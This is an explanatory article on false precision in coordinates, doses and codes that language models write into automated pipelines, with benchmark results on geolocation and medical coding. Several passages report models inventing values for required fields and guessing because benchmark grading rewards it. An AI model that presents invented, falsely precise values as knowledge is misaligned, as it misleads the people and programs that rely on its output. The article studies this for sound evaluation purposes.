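# False precision in coordinates, doses and identifiers written by language models for automated pipelines

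## What false precision is and why language models produce it

False precision means stating a value in more detail than the knowledge behind it supports. For example, a driver might read 60 miles per hour off a dial and report it as 96.56064 kilometres per hour. The dial is accurate to about one mile per hour, and the extra digits come from the conversion factor.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce false precision where it is hard to notice. Many organisations use them to turn loose text, such as a phone call or a doctor's letter, into records with named fields like latitude, dose, diagnosis code or account number. Often the record goes straight into another program, which acts on it without a person reading it first. Such a chain of programs is called a pipeline. The model may write 44.318207 in the latitude field when its training data included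 the exact location, and it may write a number with just as many decimal places when it had information only about the general region.

### Accuracy, precision and decimal places

Accuracy is how close a value is to the truth, while precision is how finely it is stated, which for a number usually means how many digits it has. *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) illustrates the difference with two answers to a question about the height of Mount Everest, "9 km" and "8,925 metres". The paper gives the true height as 8,844.43 metres, so the second answer is more accurate by 75 metres, but it is also falsely precise. By the usual convention for measurements, a figure stands for a range of half a unit either side. "9 km" therefore covers everything from 8.5 to 9.5 km, which includes the true height, while "8,925 metres" covers a single metre and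 misses by about 80.

With latitude the sums are easy. The equator is about 40,075 km long, so one degree along it is about 111 km, and a degree of latitude is close to that length everywhere. Each decimal place divides the distance by ten. The first is worth 11 km, the second 1.1 km, the third 111 metres, the fourth 11 metres, the fifth 1.1 metres and the sixth 11 centimetres. A latitude with six decimals therefore implies a position good to about the width of a hand. (Degrees of longitude shrink towards the poles, so at 45° north the sixth decimal of a longitude is worth about 8 centimetres.)

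Surplus digits can appear without any intent to deceive. The United States Capitol stands at 38° 53′ 23″ north, and one second of latitude is about 31 metres. Converting this latitude to decimal degrees on a calculator gives 38.889722, although 38.8897 preserves all the original information. Engineers keep spare digits during a calculation to stop rounding errors from accumulating, then drop them at the end. In a pipeline, each program's output is the next one's input, so there is no obvious end at which to drop the spare digits, and they tend to stay.

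### Quantities and identifiers

A quantity is a value on a scale, so a value that is close to correct is partly right. A latitude that is off by 0.001 degrees puts an ambulance about 111 metres from the patient, which is bad, but the crew could probably still hear someone shout.

An identifier is a string that names one thing, and one that is slightly wrong names something else or nothing. In the International Classification of Diseases, the code system that hospitals use for diagnoses, E10 is type 1 diabetes and E11 is type 2. Swapping the digits of E10 gives E01, a thyroid disorder caused by lack of iodine. The distance between two identifiers has no meaning. A number halfway between two patients' record numbers belongs to a third patient or to no one.

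Identifiers can also be falsely precise, at least in code systems with different levels of detail. In ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, T78.00 is a severe allergic reaction to an unspecified food and T78.01 is the same reaction to peanuts. If the notes mention only "something he ate", a model that writes T78.01 adds a fact that nobody supplied. An account number has no less specific version, so a model that doesn't know the full number should leave the field blank.

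### Four origins of a value

A value that a model writes can come from four places. The model may have *recalled* it from training, *copied* it from its input, *calculated* it, or *judged* it, meaning that it interpreted something and put the interpretation into the field. Take an invented emergency call. A parent at a campsite on a small lake says that a six-year-old boy, "about forty pounds", has eaten some cookies and cannot breathe. A model turns the call into a dispatch record:

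| Field | Value written | Kind | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | 2026-118402 | identifier | copied from the call log |
| Age | 6 | quantity | copied from the caller's words |
| Weight (kg) | 18.1437 | quantity | calculated from "about forty pounds" |
| Latitude | 44.318207 | quantity | recalled from the name of the lake |
| Receiving hospital's ID | 300417 | identifier | recalled |
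| Priority (1 to 5) | 1 | quantity | judged from the description |
| Diagnosis code | T78.01XA | identifier | judged (which illness), then recalled (its code) |
| Adrenaline dose (mg) | 0.181437 | quantity | calculated from the weight and a recalled rate of 0.01 mg per kg |

A value's appearance doesn't show where it came from. The incident number and the hospital's ID look equally official, but only the incident number was in the model's input. Some fields also have more than one origin. The model calculated the dose by multiplying a rate from its memory by a weight based on the caller's guess. The multiplication is correct, but the result has six digits even though a frightened parent's guess might be off by five pounds. The diagnosis code specifies peanuts, which the caller never mentioned.

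Values from each of the four origins go wrong differently. The model may never have learned a value it tries to recall. It may miscopy a value, or copy it correctly from a source that is wrong. Competent people may disagree about a value that requires judgement. A calculation can fail even when the question contains all the information needed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Plausible falsehoods from language models are usually called hallucinations, and researchers often divide them into those that contradict the prompt and those that contradict the outside world. For a data field, dividing errors by origin is more useful, because a wrong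 recalled latitude and a wrong sum need different repairs.

### Why people trust digits

When people state a number, how many digits they give carries some information about its accuracy. Welsh and colleagues showed 40 participants 40 facts, each with a four-digit answer that did not end in zero, then tested them on 20. Just over half of the responses (410 of 800) ended in zero, because people rounded numbers they could not quite remember. More precise responses tended to be more accurate. The link was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.22, but most of it remained after controlling for participants' stated confidence.

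Seven of the 40 people never rounded. Their average error was 23.3%, against 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues liken their answers to random number entry, because they typed a last digit even when they were unsure of it. Seven people are too few to prove much, but their behavior is a fair illustration of how a language model fills a fixed-format field.

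The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments by the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in which volunteers took precision as a sign of confidence and clearly preferred the more precise advisers. But Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report from their earlier work that precise figures lose their influence once listeners doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. A mapping program doesn't check who supplied a figure or how they knew it unless someone builds in that check. It receives 44.318207, confirms that this is a number, and places a pin on the map.

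### Why a model's digits carry no such signal

A copied value has whatever precision its source had, if the model copies it faithfully. The trouble is worst with recalled values, and it starts with how a model writes. Text comes out in tokens, short pieces of a few characters, and the model picks each one according to probabilities that depend on everything before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument that appeared in *Nature*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

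p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

A language model writes a latitude the same way it writes other text. After "44." it adds several more digits because numbers in that position usually have several more digits in the text it learned from. The first few digits may be based on real knowledge, since knowing the county is enough to fix a latitude to within a degree or so. The last few may have no basis. The probabilities can be spread almost evenly over the ten possible digits, but the model still writes one, and the record doesn't show how uncertain that choice was.

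How often should a recalled fact be wrong? Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit for models fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their trick is to turn the model into a judge of validity. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible wrong ones. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test this judge on a mixture that is half true statements and half random errors. Then

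error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and should be small after pretraining. For a birthday that the training text never mentioned, nothing marks out the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the judge does badly and the model must err. A second theorem makes this concrete for arbitrary facts, those with no pattern to learn. There the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

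The 2025 version of the paper notes that this theory does not distinguish between errors of different sizes. It therefore fits identifiers better than quantities. A patient's record number that appeared once in some document is an arbitrary fact in the theory's sense. Coordinates are a mixed case, because nearby places share leading digits, which a model can learn, but the trailing digits are arbitrary in the same way as birthdays.

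#### The format sets the number of digits

The prompt usually determines how precise the answer will look. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday in the form DD-MM, and only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. The true date is in autumn. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a better answer, but it can't be written as DD-MM. Similarly, a prompt that asks for six decimal places, as one experiment on coordinates did, fixes the number of digits in advance, regardless of the place.

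In a pipeline the format is stricter still, because a schema formally defines which fields the output must have and the type of each. A schema might require a field called "latitude" that holds a number between −90 and 90. Developers used to ask for the format in the prompt and try again when the model got it wrong. Many now use constrained decoding, in which a checker runs before each token and blocks any continuation that could not lead to output that fits the schema. *OmniStruct* (2025) says this can guarantee a valid format even when the model does not fully understand the instructions.

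OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* makes a valuable promise that a response will never omit a required field or contain a value outside a permitted list. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the 2024 launch announcement, reported that a new model with the feature matched complex schemas in 100% of OpenAI's tests, while an older model without it did so in less than 40%. OpenAI had also trained the new model to follow schemas better.

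But the guarantee covers only the form of the output. *ChopChop* (2025) formally defines constrained decoding as sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint. The constraint on latitude is that it should be a number between −90 and 90, so a point in the wrong hemisphere satisfies it. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) calls the remaining problem a semantic gap, and cites work by Reddy and colleagues which found that the constraint can itself push a model towards output that is "locally valid yet semantically incorrect". For example, a model might put most of its probability on the word "unknown" when it reaches the latitude. The schema allows only a number, so the checker rules out the word and the model chooses among digits it had rated unlikely, with no sign of this in the finished record.

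#### A required field gets a value

*PhantomFill* (2026) tested how models respond when they have no evidence for an answer. It varied only the output format: free prose, a schema with an explicit value for "no evidence", or a schema with required fields and no such value. Under the last format, all nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented an answer every time. An instruction in the prompt did not reliably help, and for four of six models it made no difference once the schema required the field. A team that had fixed the problem through careful prompt wording could bring it back by switching to structured output, without noticing.

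The type of field mattered a great deal. GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in all 20 trials when it had to choose from a fixed list, but it invented a customer quotation in none of 20, because it could write a disclaimer in the text field. *PhantomFill* did not test numbers. A number field has no more room for a disclaimer than a fixed list, so models would probably not do much better there.

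Sometimes the instructions explicitly require models to fill in values they cannot find. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models to fill a missing required field with the schema's default if there is one, or with the first entry in a list of permitted values. For text they should write hash signs or, if the field's pattern forbids those, the shortest string that fits, built from characters such as "A" and "0". They may leave the field null only if the schema says so. These rules make sense for a benchmark that needs consistent output, but in a live pipeline the first entry in a list looks exactly like a real answer, and a string of zeros may pass for an account number. Making fields optional removes some of the need for filler.

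#### Grading rewards a guess

Companies train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination, but the models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better on average however unsure the model is. A specific guess such as "September 30" also scores better on average than a true but vague answer such as "sometime in autumn", which gets no credit. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little.

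The *Nature* version shows the effect of this incentive on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell for all four, but so did accuracy. GPT-5 went from 49% correct to 42%, which would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. With a point deducted for each error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. If an error loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three. Even when told of a penalty that large, all four models guessed so often without the double-checking that their scores were negative, worse than if they had left every question blank.

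The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute. The step from leaderboards to the behaviour of a finished model is weaker, because it depends on developers choosing data, methods and models by those scores, which Kalai and colleagues assert more than they measure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same complaint about four other widely used benchmarks, and adds that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for open ones. A field with a fixed list of values is a multiple-choice question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence from training runs that gave models some reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that rewards affect how often models guess, but not whether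 leaderboards are the main reason they guess today.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is true of a chatbot, but a model filling in a required number field has no way to abstain.

A model's internal signals sometimes show doubt even when its answer does not. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten small models just before they began to answer, and compared the strongest tendency to start an answer with the strongest tendency to start an "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, scoring 0.81 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the tendency to answer was still stronger. Parts of the network that favour answering act early, and the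 parts that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse them. A small add-on program that read these internal signals raised the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points. Most pipeline builders rent a model over the internet and cannot look inside it, so they have to ask it how sure it is. Its reply is only as reliable as its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right.

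## Measuring how far off generated coordinates are

Checking a model's calibration requires knowing its real errors. Errors in coordinates are easy to measure because they are distances on the ground. A pipeline builder needs a set of places with known positions, a short script and enough model calls to see a pattern.

### Setting up the test

The test places should resemble the ones the pipeline will handle, because models know some regions much better than others. Each needs a coordinate from a source the builder trusts. The builder sends each place to the model several times, with the prompt and settings of the live system, and computes the distance from every answer to the true point. Because degrees of longitude vary in length, the usual tool is the haversine formula, which gives the distance over the surface of a sphere:

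d = 2R × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The formula treats the Earth as a perfect sphere, which introduces an error of less than 0.5% for most distances.

The median error alone can hide very large errors. In *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) further trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to turn the notes of plant and animal collectors ("1 km N of Makarora") into coordinates. For New Zealand, half of the answers were within 3.55 km, but some were so far off that the mean error was 41.95 km, almost twelve times the median. It also helps to report the share of answers within a threshold. Here 70% were within 10 km, 25% within 1 km and 8% within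 100 metres, so whether the model is accurate enough depends on the threshold the application needs.

The distances are worth keeping even when the application needs only hits and misses. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of models that work out locations from images, points out that a hit-or-miss score treats "Lower Manhattan" (about 1 km off) and "Chicago" (1,200 km off) as the same wrong answer. It also reports that some hits came from the way the test looked up the place names models gave. When the lookup could not find a neighbourhood, it returned the centre of the city. The centre of Paris was 0.761 km from one test site, so every answer no more specific than "Paris" counted as a hit within 1 km, which inflated the site's score by 20.7 percentage points. A model that gives the city centre for every address could get the same undeserved credit.

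Evaluations need to count blank answers separately, because a method that skips the hard places will tend to have a smaller average error than one that attempts them all.

Asking repeatedly makes it possible to separate bias from scatter. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the true point. Scatter is how widely the answers spread around their own average, usually given as a standard deviation. To combine the two, square each error distance, average the squares and take the square root. The result is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE, and it splits up neatly:

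RMSE² = (bias north)² + (bias east)² + (scatter north–south)² + (scatter east–west)²

### St Anne's Column

Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, ran this test on a single monument, St Anne's Column in Innsbruck, Austria. They chose a column because it is practically a point, whereas people can disagree about where the middle of a park is. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the column's coordinates to six decimal places.

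| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Bias north | 214 m | 316 m |
| Bias east | 39 m | 2–3 m |
| Scatter north–south | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Scatter east–west | 32 m | 15 m |
| RMSE | 268 m | 317 m |

Gemini's answers were much more consistent than GPT-4o's but slightly less accurate. A few repeated queries would have returned answers within a few tens of metres of each other, all about 316 metres too far north, so agreement between answers is poor evidence that they are right. Abbasi and colleagues also computed an ellipse around each model's average answer that should contain 95% of its answers. GPT-4o's ellipse extends about 376 metres north and south, far enough to include the column, while Gemini's extends 45 metres and falls well short of it.

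Averaging removes scatter but not bias. If a pipeline had averaged all 100 answers, GPT-4o's error would have dropped from 268 metres to about 218, and Gemini's from 317 to 316.

A builder probably can't measure this bias and subtract it, as one could with a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. Several of Innsbruck's more prominent landmarks, including the Golden Roof and the City Tower, stand north of the column, and Abbasi and colleagues suspect that these landmarks pull the estimates towards them. If so, the bias has a different size and direction for every monument, and no single correction exists. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on looking at a map of one site.

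The true latitude in the experiment is 47.265556. GPT-4o's average was 47.26749 and Gemini's was 47.26840. Both averages are right to two decimal places but off by two or three in the third, so the digits after that are worthless.

The reference coordinate is itself falsely precise. Its latitude and longitude, 47.265556 and 11.394167, are exactly 47° 15′ 56″ and 11° 23′ 39″. Somebody recorded the position in whole seconds and converted it to decimals, as in the example of the Capitol. A whole second fixes the latitude to within about 15 metres either way, and the longitude at Innsbruck to within about 10. This uncertainty is small compared with errors of 300 metres, but it would make it impossible to distinguish an error of 5 metres from one of 15 when testing a better model.

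Both models are old now, but *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that late-2026 models without tools still put at most 13.3% of places within 50 metres of their true locations.

Abbasi and colleagues also asked the models for the elevation of 840 points across Austria. Gemini's estimates were too low by 44 metres on average, against 114 for GPT-4o, but its errors varied more, with a standard deviation of 394 metres against 344. Combining the bias and the standard deviation gives an RMSE of about 396 metres for Gemini and 362 for GPT-4o, so Gemini was further off overall despite its smaller bias. Its worst errors were over 1,700 metres in both directions, and they largely cancelled out in the average.

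### Calculating with coordinates and recalling them

One column can't show how errors vary by region or task. The benchmark *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, February 2026) tested 14 models on 17 tasks without tools. Most of the questions used cities of more than 15,000 people from GeoNames, a public database of place names.

The gap between calculation and recall was enormous. When the question supplied two coordinates and asked for the distance between them, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9%. When the question gave a coordinate and asked which city was there, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 23.0% right and the average was 7.3%. (GPT-5.1's score on this task is 2.5% in one of the paper's tables and 12.9% in another, with GPT-5-mini's the other way round, so one table has probably swapped them.)

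Models did much better on coarser questions. They named the right country for 59% to 97% of the coordinates, depending on the model, and the right province or state for 26% to 73%. This fits the idea that the leading digits of a generated coordinate may be accurate while the rest have little basis.

One of the smaller tests is closer to what a pipeline does when it fills in a location. Truong and colleagues gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. They counted an answer as right if it was within 0.1 degrees, which is at most 11 km. The best model was right for 12.4% of cities, and the average was 8.3%.

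Results also depend heavily on where the test places are. On average, the models named the correct city 14.7% of the time in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but only 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Scores for calculating distances varied much less, from 74.6% to 83.3%, presumably because the arithmetic is the same everywhere. A team that tests its pipeline on American addresses and then deploys it in India could therefore badly overestimate the accuracy of recalled values, though its test of the calculations would still be reasonably reliable.

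The city scores are harsher than they look, because an answer that named an adjoining suburb got no credit even if the coordinate was near the boundary. Truong and colleagues also set the models to reason briefly or not at all before answering. More reasoning would probably help more with calculations than with recall, since it doesn't supply a fact the model never learned.

Calculated results can also be unreliable. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on calculating the area of a polygon, and the best scored 53.9%. In one example, GPT-4.1 named the correct formula, skipped most of the working and gave an area 5.9 times too large. The task requires a chain of trigonometric steps, and a model that abbreviates them is guessing the result.

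### Typical errors

Some mistakes recur often enough that a builder should look for them by name.

When a model recalls a place from memory, its most common error is to pick somewhere bigger or better known. Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the coordinates of Villanueva, a town in Colombia, and it answered Maicao, which is 50 km away in the same province. For Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria it answered Akure, a state capital. It also confused Rye in Australia with the English town. Large towns appear in far more text than small ones, which may explain why a model favours them when it is uncertain. These errors are hard to spot because the answer is a real place in roughly the right area.

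Hemisphere errors are larger. When asked to rewrite 2.4085° north, 42.9771° east in degrees, minutes and seconds, GPT-4.1 converted both numbers correctly but swapped the letters N and E. If the next program uses the letters, the point moves from southern Somalia to southern France, about 6,000 km away, and a schema would still accept both numbers. Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, found a related mistake in several open models, which sometimes dropped a minus sign and wrote 95.163 for −95.163, changing Houston's longitude to Tibet's. They suggest that models see both signs and compass letters in their training data and never learn a consistent meaning for the minus sign. The error was less common in larger models.

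Models can drop digits when they convert latitude and longitude to a map grid. The Universal Transverse Mercator system, which many survey maps use, divides the world into 60 zones and gives positions in metres. South of the equator, it adds 10,000,000 metres to the north–south value to keep it positive. For Ngong in Kenya, this value should have been 9,850,361, but GPT-4.1 gave 985,045, which is one digit short and puts the town in Antarctica. Its east–west value was off by 25 km, an error that would be much harder to notice.

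A builder who finds these kinds of errors should report them separately from ordinary misses, because a few flipped signs can dominate the mean error. They also need a different fix from errors caused by a model's lack of information about where a village is.

### Places that no gazetteer lists

A gazetteer is a dictionary of place names with their coordinates. If a place has an entry, a lookup is usually right and will normally be more accurate than a model's recollection. But many descriptions refer to places with no entry, such as a vanished mill or a spot "about midway between" two towns. Other methods are less accurate for these places, and models sometimes do better.

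Mioduski (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*, tested how well OpenAI models could locate land grants from 1695 to 1732. The texts describe each property by creeks, paths and neighbours, many of them long gone. He had trusted positions for 43 grants and compared the models with a hired mapping analyst, two geoparsers (programs that find place names in a text and look them up) and a rule that places each grant at the centre of the county named in its text.

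| Method | Mean error | Median error | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, five answers combined | 19.2 km | 12.2 km | 34.9% |
| o3, one answer | 23.4 km | 14.3 km | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.9 km | 25.0 km | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.5 km | 25.4 km | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with a geocoding tool | 37.2 km | 34.2 km | 16.3% |
| Human analyst | 71.4 km | 60.2 km | 4.7% |
| Stanford NER geoparser | 79.0 km | 59.5 km | 7.0% |
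| County centre | 80.3 km | 70.5 km | 4.7% |
| Mordecai-3 geoparser | 94.3 km | 55.5 km | 7.0% |

Every model, including GPT-3.5 at 43.1 km, had a lower mean error than the analyst. However, the analyst was one freelancer who spent six hours on all 43 grants and wrote a script to look up the place names. The trusted positions came from a project that mapped the grants from archival records, and a check on a sample of them found that 90% were accurate to about 6 km. The models therefore beat quick alternatives, but careful people can do much better than any of them by spending hours on each grant.

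The sample is also small. The difference between 30.2% and 34.9% within 10 km is two grants. The map used for the trusted positions may also have been in the models' training data. Mioduski checked for one form of this by hiding the landowners' names. The combined o3 error rose only from 19.2 to 20.6 km, so the model was probably not just matching names to memorized grants.

Surprisingly, a geocoding tool made GPT-4.1's coordinates less accurate. The tool searches modern maps, so it only helps if they contain the right place. If the first search finds a modern place with the same name as the old one, the model may average that point into its answer. One of the geoparsers made a similar mistake when it placed St Paul's Parish in the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km away. For o4-mini, the tool lowered the mean error from 41.6 to 37.6 km but raised the median from 27.4 to 33.6 km.

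The prompt for the models without tools specified seconds of arc to five decimal places. The fifth decimal place corresponds to about a third of a millimetre, but the answers had a median error of 14 km at best.

Masis and O'Connor used 1,000 locations from Wikipedia to test separately how well models recall coordinates and how well they work them out from a description. Three open models, given only a location's name and country, were off by 215 to 333 km on average. Given a description without the name, plus the coordinates of the landmarks it mentioned, they were off by 36 to 92 km. With those coordinates supplied, the models could calculate most of what they would otherwise have had to recall. But the largest model, Llama 405B, did better from the description alone (69 km) than with the landmarks' coordinates (92 km).

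Masis and O'Connor asked for a bounding box, a rectangle given by two latitudes and two longitudes. A box describes a lake or a district better than a point does, and it lets a test measure overlap as well as distance. Their overlap score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the predicted box that lies inside the true box with the share of the true box that the prediction covers. The best system, which got its landmark coordinates from Google Maps, scored only 0.266. Models often used the outermost landmarks as the edges of the box, even though those landmarks might be neighbouring towns outside the place.

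The collectors' notes are a cleaner test of calculation. In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of 365 New Zealand places with known positions with the made-up word "Kolombo". For each place, they gave GPT-5.1 at least three notes, such as "1 km east of Kolombo", each with the coordinates where the collector found the specimen. The model had to calculate Kolombo's position from these.

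Its main competitor was a conventional probabilistic method, which scores candidate points on a grid and picks the best. Each note adds one or more penalties to a point's score:

- for "near", −d/14, where d is the distance in km from the specimen
- for a compass direction, −a²/(2 × 47²), where a is the angle in degrees between the stated direction and the actual one
- for a stated distance d₀, a further −(d − d₀)²/(2 × 4²)

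The constants 14, 47 and 4 came from other notes about places with known positions and reflect how loosely collectors use these words. When a collector writes "north of", the true direction is typically off by 47 degrees, more than halfway to due east.

When it explained its reasoning, GPT-5.1 had a mean error of 5.89 km, against 8.95 km for the probabilistic method, because it made fewer very large errors. The probabilistic method was more accurate on a typical place, with a median error of 1.43 km against 1.80 km, and it put 36% of places within 1 km, against 28% for the model. Much of the difference in the means comes from places whose notes gave directions but no distances. For these, the probabilistic method's mean error was 34.58 km, against 6.46 km for the model. A third method, which drew strict regions from each note and looked for where they overlapped, gave no answer for 108 of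 the 365 places.

Both GPT-5.1 and the probabilistic method were off by more than 161 km for two places, Fog Peak and Rockdale. The specimens were supposedly found near these places, but their recorded coordinates were far from the gazetteer's positions, so the source data was probably wrong. Anyone running a test like this should check the largest errors by hand before attributing them to the model.

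The advantage over conventional tools also depends on the region. The earlier model from Fernando and colleagues placed 25% of New Zealand notes within 1 km, compared with 10% for GEOLocate, a standard georeferencing program. In the United States, which GEOLocate was designed for, GEOLocate placed 27% within 1 km and the model placed 7%. Training on about five times as many American records raised the model's figure to only 18%. But a version trained only on New York State records placed 67% within 1 km and was more accurate than GEOLocate there. Dense local training examples seem to matter more than the number of records.

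### Which uses can tolerate which errors

Sorting records by country can tolerate errors of tens of kilometres, except near borders. In the test by Truong and colleagues, the best model was about 97% accurate, which is good enough for a rough sort, but the weakest got two in five wrong. Flipped signs are the main danger here because they can move a record to another continent.

For a map of colonial settlement, Mioduski considers an error of about 23 km good enough to put most grants in the right county or river basin. This seems reasonable when the alternative is no map, provided that nobody mistakes the points for property boundaries. Wildlife surveys need more accuracy. The New Zealand model placed 70% of its points within 10 km, which might be enough for a national overview of a species' range, but the larger errors could put a species in the wrong habitat, such as an alpine plant on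 the coast.

In maps that combine many records, scatter usually does less harm than bias. Random errors blur the map, but some of them cancel out. Drift towards larger towns doesn't cancel out, because it moves records from villages to cities, so a health department counting cases per district would see outbreaks in the wrong places. When a use depends on each individual record, large errors matter more than bias. The median error can be low even if some records are 400 km off, so the builder should look at the mean and the largest errors.

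Sending an ambulance, delivering a parcel or marking a gas pipe requires a position accurate to tens of metres or better. None of the recalled coordinates here are nearly that accurate. The error was around 300 metres for St Anne's Column, a well-known monument in the middle of a European city. The error could easily be several kilometres for the campsite in the invented emergency call, which is on a small lake that few people have written about.

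## Measuring errors in codes and record identifiers

Errors in codes and record numbers can't be measured as distances, as errors in coordinates can, so a test sorts the answers into classes and counts the answers in each. The preparation is the same as for coordinates, except that some cases should have no right answer, so that the test can show whether the model leaves a field blank when it should.

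### Five classes of answer

Suppose the right code for the boy in the invented emergency call is T78.00XA, a severe allergic reaction to an unspecified food. The model's answer falls into one of five classes:

| Class | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | T78.00XA | The record is right |
| Nonexistent | T78.60XA | Any program that looks the code up rejects it |
| Existing but wrong | T78.02XA, the code for shellfish | The next program accepts it |
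| Correct code with the wrong label | T78.00XA, "reaction to shellfish" | It depends on whether the next program reads the code or the label |
| No code given | (blank) | Someone has to fill the gap, unless blank was right |

The scoring script should ignore formatting differences. For example, some systems store T78.00XA without the dot, but it is the same code. The script should still count a missing or added leading zero in an account number as an error, because leading zeros are part of the number.

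Wrong codes that exist are more dangerous than codes that don't. A nonexistent code usually causes a visible failure, such as a rejected insurance claim, that somebody investigates. An invented software package name can be an exception, because an attacker can register it. T78.02XA is a valid code, so it passes any check of its form or existence, and the boy's record now lists a mistaken shellfish allergy that later programs have no basis for flagging.

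Whether a wrong code is nonexistent or belongs to another record depends largely on how full the code system is. If a hospital has numbered 800,000 patients with six-digit numbers, a random six-digit number belongs to a real patient 80% of the time. If six-digit numbers also identify 5,000 hospitals, a random one belongs to a real hospital only 0.5% of the time. A model that guessed at random in both fields would therefore produce nonexistent codes for about 99.5% of hospitals but only 20% of patients. A low rate of nonexistent codes is thus weak evidence that the rest are right.

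A more useful figure is the share of errors among the codes that an existence check would let through. If C answers are correct and W are existing but wrong, it is

error rate after an existence check = W / (C + W)

Asking the model for a label as well as a code takes little extra effort and provides a second piece of evidence. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong. Often only the code is wrong, and a program may be able to recover the right one from the label.

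An evaluation should count blanks separately for cases where a code was available and cases where blank was the right answer. A combined count doesn't distinguish a model that correctly leaves fields blank from one that omits available codes.

### Partial credit

In a code system with levels, a wrong code can be partly right. The first three characters of an ICD-10 code give the category and the rest add detail, so a test can score each answer once on the full code and once on the category. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, scored a small Llama model this way after training it to code real hospital notes. Of 2,211 first-choice codes, 1,530 (69%) were exactly right and 1,927 (87%) were in the right category. So 397 of the 681 wrong codes (58%) had the right first three characters.

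Whether those 397 should get any credit depends on how the codes will be used. T78.02 in place of T78.00 is accurate enough for a researcher who counts allergic reactions by category, but not for a hospital kitchen planning the boy's meals.

Scoring codes by category can greatly overstate a model's accuracy. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) compared only the first three characters of each code. Category R06 covers abnormal breathing, including breathlessness (R06.0) and hiccups (R06.6), so a model that coded hiccups as breathlessness would have been marked correct.

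It also helps to record whether each miss is too broad or too specific. A code that is broader than the notes allow loses information but is still true, whereas one that is too specific is falsely precise. Hou and colleagues found that errors of level sometimes became more common after training, because the models attempted specific codes where they had previously used broad ones. To detect this, a script needs a list of which codes mean "unspecified", because it can't tell from the number of characters. T78.00 and T78.01 are equally long, but only T78.01 names a food.

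### Codes recalled from memory

The Human Phenotype Ontology is a vocabulary of over 18,000 terms for the signs of disease, which specialists use to diagnose rare conditions. Each term has a seven-digit identifier. For example, HP:0001250 stands for seizure and HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination.

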